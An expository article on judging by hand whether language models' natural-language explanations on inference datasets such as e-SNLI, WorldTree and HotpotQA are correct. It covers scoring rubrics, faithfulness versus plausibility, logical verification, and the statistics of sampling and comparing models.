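# Checking by hand whether language models' explanations are correct on inference datasets

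## What explanations on inference datasets are and why people check them by hand

An inference dataset is a large collection of short problems about whether one text follows from another, or which answer follows from given facts. Researchers use these datasets to train and test language models. Since the late 2010s, they have also asked models to explain their answers in a sentence or more of ordinary language. To check these explanations by hand, a person reads each one and decides whether it is correct.

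The best-known problem of this kind is natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means that the premise rules it out, and neutral means neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the dataset of the same name, with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction. The worker who explained it wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." This adds a fact that neither text states, that holding a stick involves using hands. An explanation that a person wrote and the dataset stores as a reference is called a gold explanation.

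"Follows" has a loose, everyday sense here. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) told workers to write sentences that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given the premise and what the workers knew about the world. The labels also depend on whether the two texts are taken to describe the same people and things. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. In the example above, the adult with the stick and the adult walking away have to be the same person.

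Multiple-choice science questions fit the same mould once someone turns them into statements. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, treat the question as a sentence with a gap. The right answer goes into the gap, and the completed sentence becomes the conclusion. The facts in the explanation become the premises, along with any background sentences in the question. Take "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?", with the answer "electricity production". The explanation consists of two facts, that differential heating of air produces wind and that people use wind to produce electricity. In symbols:

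produces(heating, wind) ∧ used-for(wind, electricity) ⇒ harnessed-for(heating, electricity)

Wind appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the explanation has to introduce it. Most readers accept the step immediately, although deriving "harnessed for" from "produces" and "used for" takes some common sense as well as logic. For NLI pairs labelled entailment, Valentino and colleagues add the explanation to the original premise and take the hypothesis as the conclusion.

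### The main datasets

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions as premises and had workers on an online marketplace write the hypotheses without seeing the photos. e-SNLI adds human-written explanations to SNLI, one for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

MNLI, also known as MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and was designed to be harder. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction, because captions seldom involve time, belief or possibility. For SICK, Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, collected about 10,000 pairs that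 avoid proper names and idioms. Workers chose a label for each pair and rated how closely its two sentences are related.

MNLI and SICK have labels but no gold explanations, so judges have to decide whether an explanation is correct from the sentence pair itself. *MorphNLI* (2025) manually compares explanations from its own system with those from two general language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on a random sample from each dataset.

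The question-answering datasets store a different kind of explanation. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019), the source of the wind question, has 9,980 science questions with eight options each. It supplies two facts for every question, plus the statement that results from combining them. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,680 elementary science questions and builds its explanations from a store of reusable sentences, using about six per question. One question asks what would best help a tree survive a forest fire (thick bark). Its explanation includes "A tree is a kind of living thing" because Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues wanted to leave almost nothing for the reader to fill in. A second version has 4,376 questions, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

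HotpotQA has 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles, most of which need facts from two articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, had workers mark the sentences that establish each answer. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the group's album was released. Its explanation is five marked sentences, with no text on how they fit together. Someone judging a HotpotQA explanation can therefore check only whether it includes the right sentences, and has no argument to assess as they would with e-SNLI.

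### Answer first or explanation first

A model can answer first and then explain its answer (predict-then-explain), or write the explanation first and then answer (explain-then-predict).

Camburu and colleagues built systems of both kinds. In their predict-then-explain system, one part of a neural network turned the premise and hypothesis into numbers and predicted a label. Another part used those numbers and the label to generate the explanation word by word. Their explain-then-predict system used two separate networks. The first generated an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and the second predicted the label from the explanation alone.

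Explanations in e-SNLI usually reveal the label, and a network given only the explanation predicted the right label 96.83% of the time. Predicting labels this way would not work on every dataset, because some explanations fit more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". Generating the explanation before the label lowered label accuracy slightly, from 83.96% to 81.71% in the better of two versions, but a larger share of the explanations were correct.

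The order of prediction and explanation also affects what an explanation can reveal about the model. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that in the predict-then-explain system, the explanation generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings, so it can produce a good reason for a label that the classifier chose on different grounds. In the explain-then-predict system, the label depends only on the explanation, but why the first network wrote that explanation remains unknown.

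In today's language models, one network both predicts the answer and explains it, and the wording of the prompt can determine which comes first. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) classes a model's explanations of its own predictions as "post-hoc" because the model generates them after the prediction. Such text cannot have influenced the answer that precedes it. Many current models blur the distinction by writing a long stretch of reasoning, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user. A study of such a model has to specify which of these texts the judges read.

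### Four questions about one explanation

"Correct" can mean four different things, as one pair from the e-SNLI test set shows. The premise describes a blond-haired doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals. The hypothesis is "A man is eating pb and j" (peanut butter and jelly). One model labeled the pair a contradiction and explained, "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously."

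1. Is the label right? Yes, the gold label is contradiction as well.
2. Is the explanation factual, in the sense that its statements agree with the text or with the world? No. People read over lunch all the time.
3. Is the explanation consistent, in the sense that it supports the label the model gave? Yes. If nobody could look and eat at once, the two people with the manuals could not be eating.
4. Is the explanation faithful, in the sense that it reflects what actually led the model to its label? Reading it cannot settle this.

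Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation a score of 0. Another of their models also picked contradiction for the pair, with the explanation "A man is not a woman", and got the full score of 1. That sentence is true, and it supports the label if both people in the premise are women, but the premise gives only the doctor's sex. A stricter judge could have asked about the assistant's, so whether an explanation counts as correct depends on the criteria of the particular study.

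An explanation can also be sound when the label is wrong. In another example, the premise is that three young men in hoods are standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the predict-then-explain model predicted neutral. Its explanation was that standing in the middle of a street does not mean posing. This is true and supports "neutral", but it leaves out the camera. Camburu and colleagues scored the explanation 0, though they granted that it was correct in itself.

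Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to see, because an unfaithful explanation may have nothing visibly wrong with it. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work by Gururangan and others, in which a model that read only the hypotheses in SNLI labelled 67% of them correctly. It could do so because certain words occur mostly with one label, as "sleeping" does with contradiction. A model could pick contradiction because of one such word and then write a good reason that played no part in the choice. Camburu and colleagues therefore call an explanation "correct" if it gives the right argument for the gold label and "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model decided. Testing for faithfulness takes experiments on the model itself. Readers most easily notice whether an explanation is plausible, meaning convincing, but a plausible explanation can fail on any of the four questions.

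The same hypothesis-only shortcut is a good reason to look at explanations, because a correct explanation is much harder to get by luck or by shortcut than a correct label. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypotheses alone, one found the right label for 66 of 100 test examples, while another produced correct explanations for only about 7 of 100.

### Why checking began by hand

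Reading explanations one at a time is slow, and a faster measure, BLEU, was available from research on machine translation. BLEU counts how many of the words and sequences of up to four words in a generated text also occur in reference texts that people wrote. It gives every word the same weight, so a dropped "not" or a wrong verb removes only a few matches even when it reverses the meaning.

Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test pair. They used two as references and computed BLEU scores against them for the third human explanation and for the output of their predict-then-explain model. The model scored 22.40 out of 100 and the human explanations 22.51. Camburu and colleagues then read the model's explanations for the first 100 test examples and found that only about a third were correct where the model had predicted the right label. In a separate hand-check, the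 human explanations had an error rate of just under 10%. The two sets of explanations differed greatly in correctness despite their nearly equal BLEU scores, and Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task.

One of the generated explanations shows how this can happen. The premise has three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis has them putting out a fire inside it. The model's explanation says "three firemen" "are putting out of a subway station", and adds that this doesn't imply they are putting out a fire. The explanation would be right if the first "putting" were "coming", but it got a 0. The faulty sentence would still have a BLEU score of about 87 against the corrected version, since 20 of its 21 words match, along with 18 of 20 word pairs, 16 of 19 triples and 14 of 18 four-word sequences. A good explanation in different words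 would score far lower. The human score is only 22.51 because people who agree on a reason still phrase it differently.

Later studies mostly found the same weakness. *e-ViL* (2021), which covers explanations for problems combining images and text, compared automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best correlation was 0.293, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and it came from measures other than BLEU. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) reports BLEU scores on e-SNLI but adds a large study with paid online raters, because such scores miss much of what a model can explain. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls human evaluation "almost necessary".

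*GLUCOSE* (2020), a dataset of explanations for events in short stories, is an exception. BLEU tracked human scores closely there, with a correlation of 0.891. The explanations follow a partly fixed pattern, which leaves less room for rewording, and the judges had learned the task beforehand. So word overlap can work when the form of an explanation is tightly constrained, which is not the case for free text like that in e-SNLI.

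Automatic checkers now do more than count words. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write explanations for NLI labels and to give the probability that an explanation makes sense for its label. People still judge explanations too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants ranked 120 generated explanations of fact-checking verdicts on 40 claims, by helpfulness, coverage, lack of repetition, consistency with the input and overall quality. Such a ranking shows which explanations readers prefer, but to find out whether even the best one is correct, someone has to set a standard and check each explanation against it.

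Each decision in this work limits the next, so researchers first write down the criteria that an explanation must meet. They then draw a sample small enough to read and choose the judges who will read it. If an explanation has several steps, the judges examine each step and how it connects to the others. Once the judges have finished, researchers can use the counts to compare models, compare datasets, or compare the judges with an automatic checker.

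## Deciding what counts as a correct explanation

Judges can mark an explanation right or wrong, give partial credit, assess its facts and reasoning separately, or translate it into logic.

### Right or wrong

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four judges whether each explanation made sense for its label, and the judges answered yes, no or "I don't know". The judges had written the explanations themselves at least a month earlier, for 500 MNLI pairs, and on rereading they no longer endorsed about 11% of their own. A yes or no is enough for a mistake as plain as one of these, which said that "the speaker does not understand" about a pair on Jesuits in Asia and was rejected by all four judges.

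Marking an explanation as acceptable or not is faster than answering detailed questions about it. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to judge explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The workers took 35 to 39 seconds to mark five explanations as acceptable or not, and about a minute to answer a longer list of questions about one explanation.

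The drawback of an acceptability verdict is that nobody can tell what the judge objected to. When Wiegreffe and colleagues compared these verdicts with the answers to the longer list of questions, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with good grammar, 0.22 with support for the label and 0.17 with factual accuracy. All three correlations are weak, but it is worrying that the one with grammar was the highest.

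Judges also differ in how strict they are. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that some people want strict deduction while others accept a common-sense step. They replaced the single verdict with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote more than 30 conditions that fix or limit the score. Their judges agreed 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets where judges were asked little more than whether the reasoning went wrong. Part of the gain may have come from using four of the paper's own authors as judges.

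In *e-ViL*, judges rate each explanation as yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The two weak options show that a judge was hesitant, but not the reason.

### Partial credit

Camburu and colleagues score each e-SNLI explanation as k/n, where n is the number of arguments it needs and k is the number it gives. An explanation of entailment needs an argument for every part of the hypothesis that is not already in the premise. An explanation of neutral or contradiction needs only one argument, because a single unsupported or impossible part of the hypothesis is enough to rule out entailment.

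In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The gold explanation is that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. Either point alone would have received full marks. By contrast, one model correctly labelled a pair about three hooded men posing for a picture as entailment, but its explanation scored 0.33 because it gave only one of the three required arguments, that young men are people.

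An explanation that merely wraps the premise and hypothesis in a stock phrase scores zero. Typical templates are "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment and "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral. While building the dataset, Camburu and colleagues found that 11% of explanations were fewer than ten edits away from a template, and had them rewritten.

Partial credit separates an unfinished explanation from a wrong one, unlike a yes-or-no judgment. But the judges have to agree on how many arguments a complete explanation needs, and an average of 50% could mean that half the explanations are perfect or that all of them are half finished. The standard is also harder to meet for entailment than for the other labels. The human explanations in e-SNLI had an error rate of 19.55% on entailment, 7.26% on neutral and 9.38% on contradiction. Camburu and colleagues attribute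 the higher rate on entailment partly to workers who stopped after one argument, which would have been enough for the other two labels.

### Correct, too vague or incorrect

Luu, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a three-way scale outside inference datasets. In *Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents*, models wrote a sentence explaining how one scientific paper relates to another. Two of the authors then marked 50 sentences from each of two systems as correct, too vague (but not incorrect), or incorrect.

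Thirteen of the 100 sentences were too vague. One was about two papers that both use distant supervision, a way of training models without labelling each example by hand. The sentence included the phrase "one of the most widely used distant supervision techniques", which is on topic but doesn't show what one paper took from the other.

The scale is easy to learn, and judges don't have to force such sentences into "right" or "wrong". But its middle category includes both half-finished arguments and empty remarks. In an earlier round, Luu and colleagues asked two separate questions, whether an explanation was specific and whether it was correct. For one system, 72% of the answers about specificity and 64% of those about correctness were positive, but only 55% of the explanations were both specific and correct. Some explanations were therefore specific but wrong, which the three-way scale cannot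 show.

### Separate verdicts on facts and support

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, judge separately whether an explanation is factual and whether it is consistent. To count as factual, an explanation must be grounded in the input text, not just true of the world.

Two explanations from a harder version of HotpotQA show why an explanation's factuality is judged separately from its consistency with the model's answer. One question asks how many chapters an artist's best-known manga has. The text gives 24, but the model's explanation gives 64, a number from a passage about something else, and the model answers 64. This explanation is consistent but not factual. Another question asks whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The explanation correctly gives their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but the model answers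 Atzerodt, so the explanation is factual but doesn't support the answer. A single verdict would mark both explanations wrong without showing which kind of error each one contains.

On e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett scored explanations only for consistency, because the explanations often rely on common knowledge that can't be confirmed from the two sentences. *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models* (2024) avoids this problem by having judges use their own experience of the world as well as the text.

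Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, judge whether an explanation supports its label as if the explanation were true. This keeps the verdict on support separate from the verdict on truth. In one of their examples, the premise is that a temple to Jupiter stood on a site before a church did, and the hypothesis is that the church had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals. GPT-3 chose contradiction and gave the explanation that this "may or may not have been true". The explanation is plausible, but it supports the neutral label.

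An explanation can be true and support the label while telling the reader nothing new. In *REV* (2022) and *RORA* (2024), judges therefore first decide whether the explanation supports the answer and, if it does, rate how much information it adds. Under *RORA*'s instructions, a paraphrase of the answer adds none.

Some recent studies use broader ratings. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, judges score criteria such as coverage from 1 to 7. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), participants rate e-SNLI explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence. Trustworthiness and coherence ratings measure how plausible an explanation is, so a false but well-written explanation could score high on both.

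### Translating the explanation into logic

Valentino and colleagues set the strictest standard with a method called Explanation Entailment Verification. Judges test whether the answer follows logically from the explanation and then put the explanation into one of five classes.

A WorldTree question about bean plants shows how it works. The question is which trait is not affected by changes in the environment, and the right answer is seed type. The explanation, slightly shortened, has six sentences:

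1. The seed type of a plant is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired characteristics.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is an organism.
5. A bean plant is a plant.
6. "Trait" is a synonym of "characteristic".

The judges restate the problem as premises and a conclusion, as with the wind question. Here the conclusion is that changes in a bean plant's environment do not affect its seed type.

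**Formalise.** They then write each sentence in first-order logic. A verb becomes an event with participants, so "x affects y" means that there is an event of affecting, with x as its agent (what does the affecting) and y as its patient (what it affects). The conclusion becomes:

∀x,y,z,w,e: beanPlant(x) ∧ environment(y,x) ∧ changeIn(z,y) ∧ trait(w,x) ∧ seedType(w,x) ∧ affecting(e) ∧ agent(e,z) → ¬patient(e,w)

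If z is a change in a bean plant's environment and w is the plant's seed type, then z never affects w.

Finally, the judges classify the explanation by checking whether its conclusion follows. Here it doesn't, because sentence 3 says that the environment affects acquired characteristics but leaves open whether it also affects inherited ones. Valentino and colleagues apply a principle of charity and read the sentence as "affects only". Even then the argument lacks a premise, because sentence 3 is about the environment and the question is about changes in the environment. The missing premise is that if a change in the environment affects a trait, then the environment affects it.

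With that premise the proof goes through. Suppose a change in the environment did affect seed type. Then the environment would affect it, so seed type would be an acquired characteristic. But sentence 1 says that it is inherited, and sentence 2 says that it can't be both. Since one reasonable premise repairs the argument, the explanation belongs in the third of the five classes:

1. **Valid and non-redundant.** The conclusion follows and every premise is needed. "A violin is an instrument" explains why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument.
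2. **Valid, but redundant premises.** The conclusion follows, but at least one premise is unnecessary. This class includes explanations that just repeat the conclusion.
3. **Missing plausible premise.** The conclusion would follow if the judges added something reasonable.
4. **Logical error.** The explanation confuses "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or reverses an implication. One explanation argues that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system.
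5. **No discernible argument.** The judges can find neither a reasonable premise to add nor a simple error. One explanation for why plants require animals to reproduce is that plants need seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. It would work if only animals did so, but wind does too.

This method finds gaps that most readers would miss, and most of the gold explanations that Valentino and colleagues examined were invalid. But the method is slow, and the judges need training in formal semantics.

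Each explanation goes into only one class, which can hide a second fault. The bean-plant explanation lacks a premise, but it also includes sentence 6, which the proof doesn't need because sentence 1 already calls seed type a characteristic. The classes also don't cover whether the premises are true, and a valid argument can have false premises. An explanation may also support the right option without ruling out the others. For the multiple-choice datasets, Valentino and colleagues had judges flag that problem separately.

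### One example under every scheme

Suppose the premise is "Two dogs run along a beach", the hypothesis is "Animals are outdoors", and the label is entailment. An explanation needs two arguments, that dogs are animals and that a beach is outdoors. The table lists the verdicts on five possible explanations, with true general knowledge counted as factual.

| Explanation | Right or wrong | k/n | Three-way scale | Factual | Consistent | Explanation Entailment Verification |
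|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs are animals, and a beach is outdoors." | Right | 2/2 | Correct | Yes | Yes | Valid and non-redundant |
| "Dogs are animals." | Depends on the judge | 1/2 | Too vague | Yes | Yes | Missing plausible premise |
| "Two dogs run along a beach implies animals are outdoors." | Depends on the judge | 0 | Too vague | Yes | Yes | Valid and non-redundant |
| "The dogs are chasing a ball. Dogs are animals, and a beach is outdoors." | Depends on the judge | 2/2 | Incorrect | No | Yes | Valid, but redundant premises |
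| "All animals are dogs, and a beach is outdoors." | Wrong | 1/2 | Incorrect | No | No | Logical error |

The criteria differ most on explanations that restate the premise and hypothesis. Such an explanation scores zero under the e-SNLI rule but falls in the best class under Explanation Entailment Verification. For example, the premise and "if two dogs run along a beach, then animals are outdoors" together entail the hypothesis in one step, with no redundant statements. But the explanation doesn't tell the reader why the hypothesis follows from the premise.

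A restatement can still explain something. One gold explanation in e-SNLI reads, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." It has nearly the same form as the template, but it states the step from leaning to touching, which is what needed explaining. The explanation about the dogs combines two steps without stating either.

The e-SNLI rule doesn't penalize the invented ball because it counts only the arguments that are present, and in the logical scheme the ball is just an unneeded premise. Judges rating factuality can catch it, but only if they have a clear idea of what "grounded in the input" means. If every statement had to appear in the input, even the best explanation in the table would fail, because the input doesn't say that dogs are animals. If judges ruled out only contradictions, the ball would pass. A better rule is to allow general knowledge and reject invented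 details about the particular scene.

Two of the explanations score 1/2 for different reasons. "Dogs are animals" is true but incomplete, while the one with the reversed implication contains a false statement. An average of k/n scores does not distinguish between these two problems.

Even the explanation in the top row counts as valid only if the judges read it charitably. A strict logician could object that it leaves out the step from running along a beach to being on the beach, much as nothing linked the environment to changes in the environment.

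### Hard cases

**Unstated common knowledge.** When an explanation leaves out a step, Weir and colleagues ask whether a 10-year-old would fill it in. If so, the explanation can still score 4 out of 5 and pass. If not, it can score at most 3 and fails. This works well for science questions, where the missing step may be what the question is testing, but badly for captions. A 10-year-old knows that a beach is outdoors and that dogs are animals, so there would be nothing left to explain. For pairs like those in SNLI, the e-SNLI rule of one argument for each new part of the hypothesis is more useful.

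A model can give a sound explanation for a wrong label, and papers score this case differently. Camburu and colleagues left out explanations with wrong labels when they calculated the share of correct ones, while *e-ViL* counts them as zero in its overall score. The predict-then-explain model for e-SNLI got 20 of 100 labels wrong, and counting those explanations as zero would lower its share of correct explanations from about 35% to about 28%.

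Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided the problem by giving GPT-3 the gold label and having it explain that label. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the label, so they told judges to treat the gold label as correct. They warn that leaving out wrong answers may make explanations look better than they are. Another drawback is that the model is no longer explaining its own answer.

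Sometimes the gold label isn't the only reasonable one. In one pair, the premise is that a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators all chose neutral, but when Jiang and colleagues collected new labels, one annotator chose entailment because museums generally attract many people. A judge who accepts only neutral would give that explanation zero, although many readers would find it sensible. It is safer to record separate verdicts on the label and the explanation.

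A convincing argument for a wrong answer is also a reason to check the facts again. Weir and colleagues had judges score the factuality of explanations for answers to multiple-choice science questions, and no explanation of a wrong answer passed. They did not have factuality scored for HotpotQA, and some explanations of wrong answers passed.

A statement in an explanation can be true but irrelevant. "Dogs have fur" is true, but it doesn't help show that animals are outdoors. Weir and colleagues test for this by removing the statement and checking whether the conclusion loses support. A statement is irrelevant if removing it makes no difference even when it is the only statement in the explanation. It is redundant if it would support the conclusion on its own but adds no support when the other statements are present. "Dogs belong to the animal kingdom" is redundant next to "Dogs are animals",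 but it isn't irrelevant.

In their scheme, one clearly irrelevant statement fails an explanation. They were building a system that tries to prove every statement it uses, so an irrelevant one wastes computation. Someone reading a finished explanation loses only a few seconds, so the judge can probably note the irrelevant statement without failing the explanation, unless it contains nothing else.

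### A short rubric

A reader who wants to check NLI explanations could start with these rules:

1. Write down whether the model's label matches the gold label. Then judge the explanation as a reason for the label the model gave.
2. Before reading the explanation, list the arguments that this label needs. For entailment, that means one for each part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't already contain. For neutral or contradiction, any one good argument will do.
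3. Mark a statement as false if it contradicts the text, is untrue of the world, or invents a detail about the scene. Allow true general knowledge.
4. Assume for a moment that every statement is true, and decide whether together they support the label. If the explanation only repeats the premise and hypothesis, the answer is no.
5. Count how many of the needed arguments it gives. Note irrelevant or repeated statements without taking anything off for them.
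6. Call the explanation **correct** if nothing in it is false, it supports the label and no needed argument is missing. Call it **incomplete** if the only fault is a missing argument. Otherwise, call it **incorrect** and write down why.

Under these rules, the first explanation in the table is correct, "Dogs are animals" is incomplete, and the other three are incorrect.

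## Drawing the sample and counting the results

The SNLI test set has 10,000 sentence pairs, too many to check carefully by hand. Researchers therefore score a sample, often of about 100 explanations, and use the share that are correct to estimate the share in the whole set.

### How many items to read

Suppose judges find 50 of 100 explanations correct. Another 100 from the same test set might give 45 or 56. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this variation. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For a share p among n items, the usual formula is:

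p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is the share of explanations judged correct in a random sample of n, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, so the interval is 50% plus or minus about 10 points. The margin falls to about 5 points with 400 explanations and about 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin requires reading four times as many explanations.

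Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for tests with many questions, but it works less well on samples of the size people usually check by hand. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the score is near 0% or 100%. For example, if all 20 explanations in a sample are correct, it gives a margin of error of zero.

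Bowyer and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval, among other methods. With z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 correct out of 20, this method gives an interval of 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends it for samples of 15 to 100 items. Both papers advise against the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data, because its intervals are usually too narrow at these sizes.

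For partial credit such as the k/n score, both formulas above tend to give intervals that are slightly too wide, because fractional scores vary less than scores of only 0 or 1. Miller instead calculates the standard error from the spread of the actual scores.

### The first 100 test items

Camburu and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,000 human explanations in e-SNLI, but they scored their models' explanations on the first 100 test items. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) also used the first 100 test items, for ten systems. This is convenient because anyone can find the same items, every model gets the same pairs, and researchers can't pick the ones that make their model look good.

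The risk comes from the order of the file. In the copy of e-SNLI on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, the first 100 rows contain only 34 different premises. Bowman and colleagues had each worker write three hypotheses for a caption, one per label, and the resulting pairs are next to each other in the file. Some of the premises are also similar. Nine of the 100 rows are about a man looking at a bicycle or at bicycle repairs, and five are about someone playing the violin in a group.

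Explanations for the same premise may succeed or fail together, so 100 items can contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. If all the explanations for a premise always got the same verdict, the sample would contain only as much information as 34 unrelated items, and the margin would be about 17 points instead of 10. The real margin is probably between the two. Miller gives a formula for the "clustered" standard error, which accounts for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

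The first 100 items may also be harder or easier than the rest. Kumar and Talukdar's version of an earlier system labelled 86.22% of the whole SNLI test set correctly, but only 77 of the first 100 pairs. Nine of their ten systems did worse on the first 100 than on the full set, although most of the gaps were small. Anyone who checks explanations by hand can make this comparison without labelling anything new, since the dataset already includes the correct labels.

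Even "the first 100" can mean two different samples. The Hugging Face copy of SNLI includes a pair with no gold label, about a cowboy falling off a horse, that e-SNLI leaves out. One item hardly changes a percentage, but from row 47 on, the row numbers no longer match, so someone who matched verdicts from the two files by row number would compare explanations of different pairs.

### Other ways to choose items

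A random sample removes the effect of file order. For SNLI, it makes sense to draw premises at random and then take one pair from each. However, some groups in a random sample may be small. Among 100 random pairs, about 33 will be entailments, and a score for those alone has a margin of error of about 17 points. Researchers should also publish the list of sampled items so that others can repeat the check.

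To make sure every group is large enough, researchers can stratify, which means drawing a fixed number of items from each label or topic. This changes little for SNLI, because its labels are nearly balanced (36 entailment, 31 neutral and 33 contradiction in the first 100 e-SNLI rows). In less balanced datasets, it can distort the overall average. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) studies models that explain why a law does or doesn't apply to a court case, and its sample contains 10 explanations of why each law applied and 5 of why it didn't. A rare law therefore counts as much as a common one. This helps researchers find weak topics, but to estimate how often explanations are correct in ordinary use, they have to weight each group by how common it is.

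The same study sampled only explanations of correct predictions, because it had already measured predictive ability. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (2021) also uses only correct predictions. It takes the first six from each of 60 splits of the data, 360 in total, with equal numbers per label in classification tasks. Sampling only correct predictions saves the judges' time, but it leaves out what a model writes when it is wrong. It can also give a weak model an easier test, since the items it answers correctly are likely to be the easy ones.

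Researchers comparing explanations for right and wrong answers can sample equal numbers of both. The sample's overall average is then a poor estimate of how often explanations are correct across the whole dataset. For example, if a model answers 90% of items correctly, and its explanations are correct for 80% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, then 73% of all its explanations are correct (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10). A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would give 45%.

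### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models explain the same 100 items, and judges accept 70 explanations from model A and 60 from model B. If these were two separate samples, the difference of 10 points would have a margin of about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. But some items are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. It requires the verdicts on each item:

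| | B correct | B incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 55 | 15 |
| **A incorrect** | 5 | 25 |

The 80 items on which both models got the same verdict don't show which is better. On the other 20, A won 15 times and B 5 times. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven. The "mid-p" version, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, counts the observed split at half its probability and gives p = 0.027. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 19 percentage points.

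The totals alone could not have shown this. If A alone had been correct on 30 items and B alone on 20, with both correct on 40 and neither on 10, the totals would still be 70 and 60, but p would be about 0.16. Separate error bars don't solve the problem either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives separate margins of around 7 points, so a reader with only those margins needs a gap of about 10 points (√2 × 7) before trusting a difference.

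Miller also gives a formula for planning the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 0.05 threshold, the number of items should be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the two models' scores. If the models get different verdicts on 20% of items, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 150 items, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620. A hand-check of 100 items will therefore miss many real improvements.

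Current models can write a different explanation each time for the same item, which adds more variation. Judges could read two explanations per item, but they would usually learn more from new items. In an example from Miller, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it.

When many models are compared, some differences will also look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. After a correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. Kumar and Talukdar have ten systems, and therefore 45 pairs, but only 100 items on which to compare them.

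### The e-SNLI scores of 2018

Explanations from Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model scored 34.68% under the k/n rule. The score covers only the 80 of the first 100 test items that the model labelled correctly, because the model explains whichever label it has chosen. With 80 items, the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 25% to 46%.

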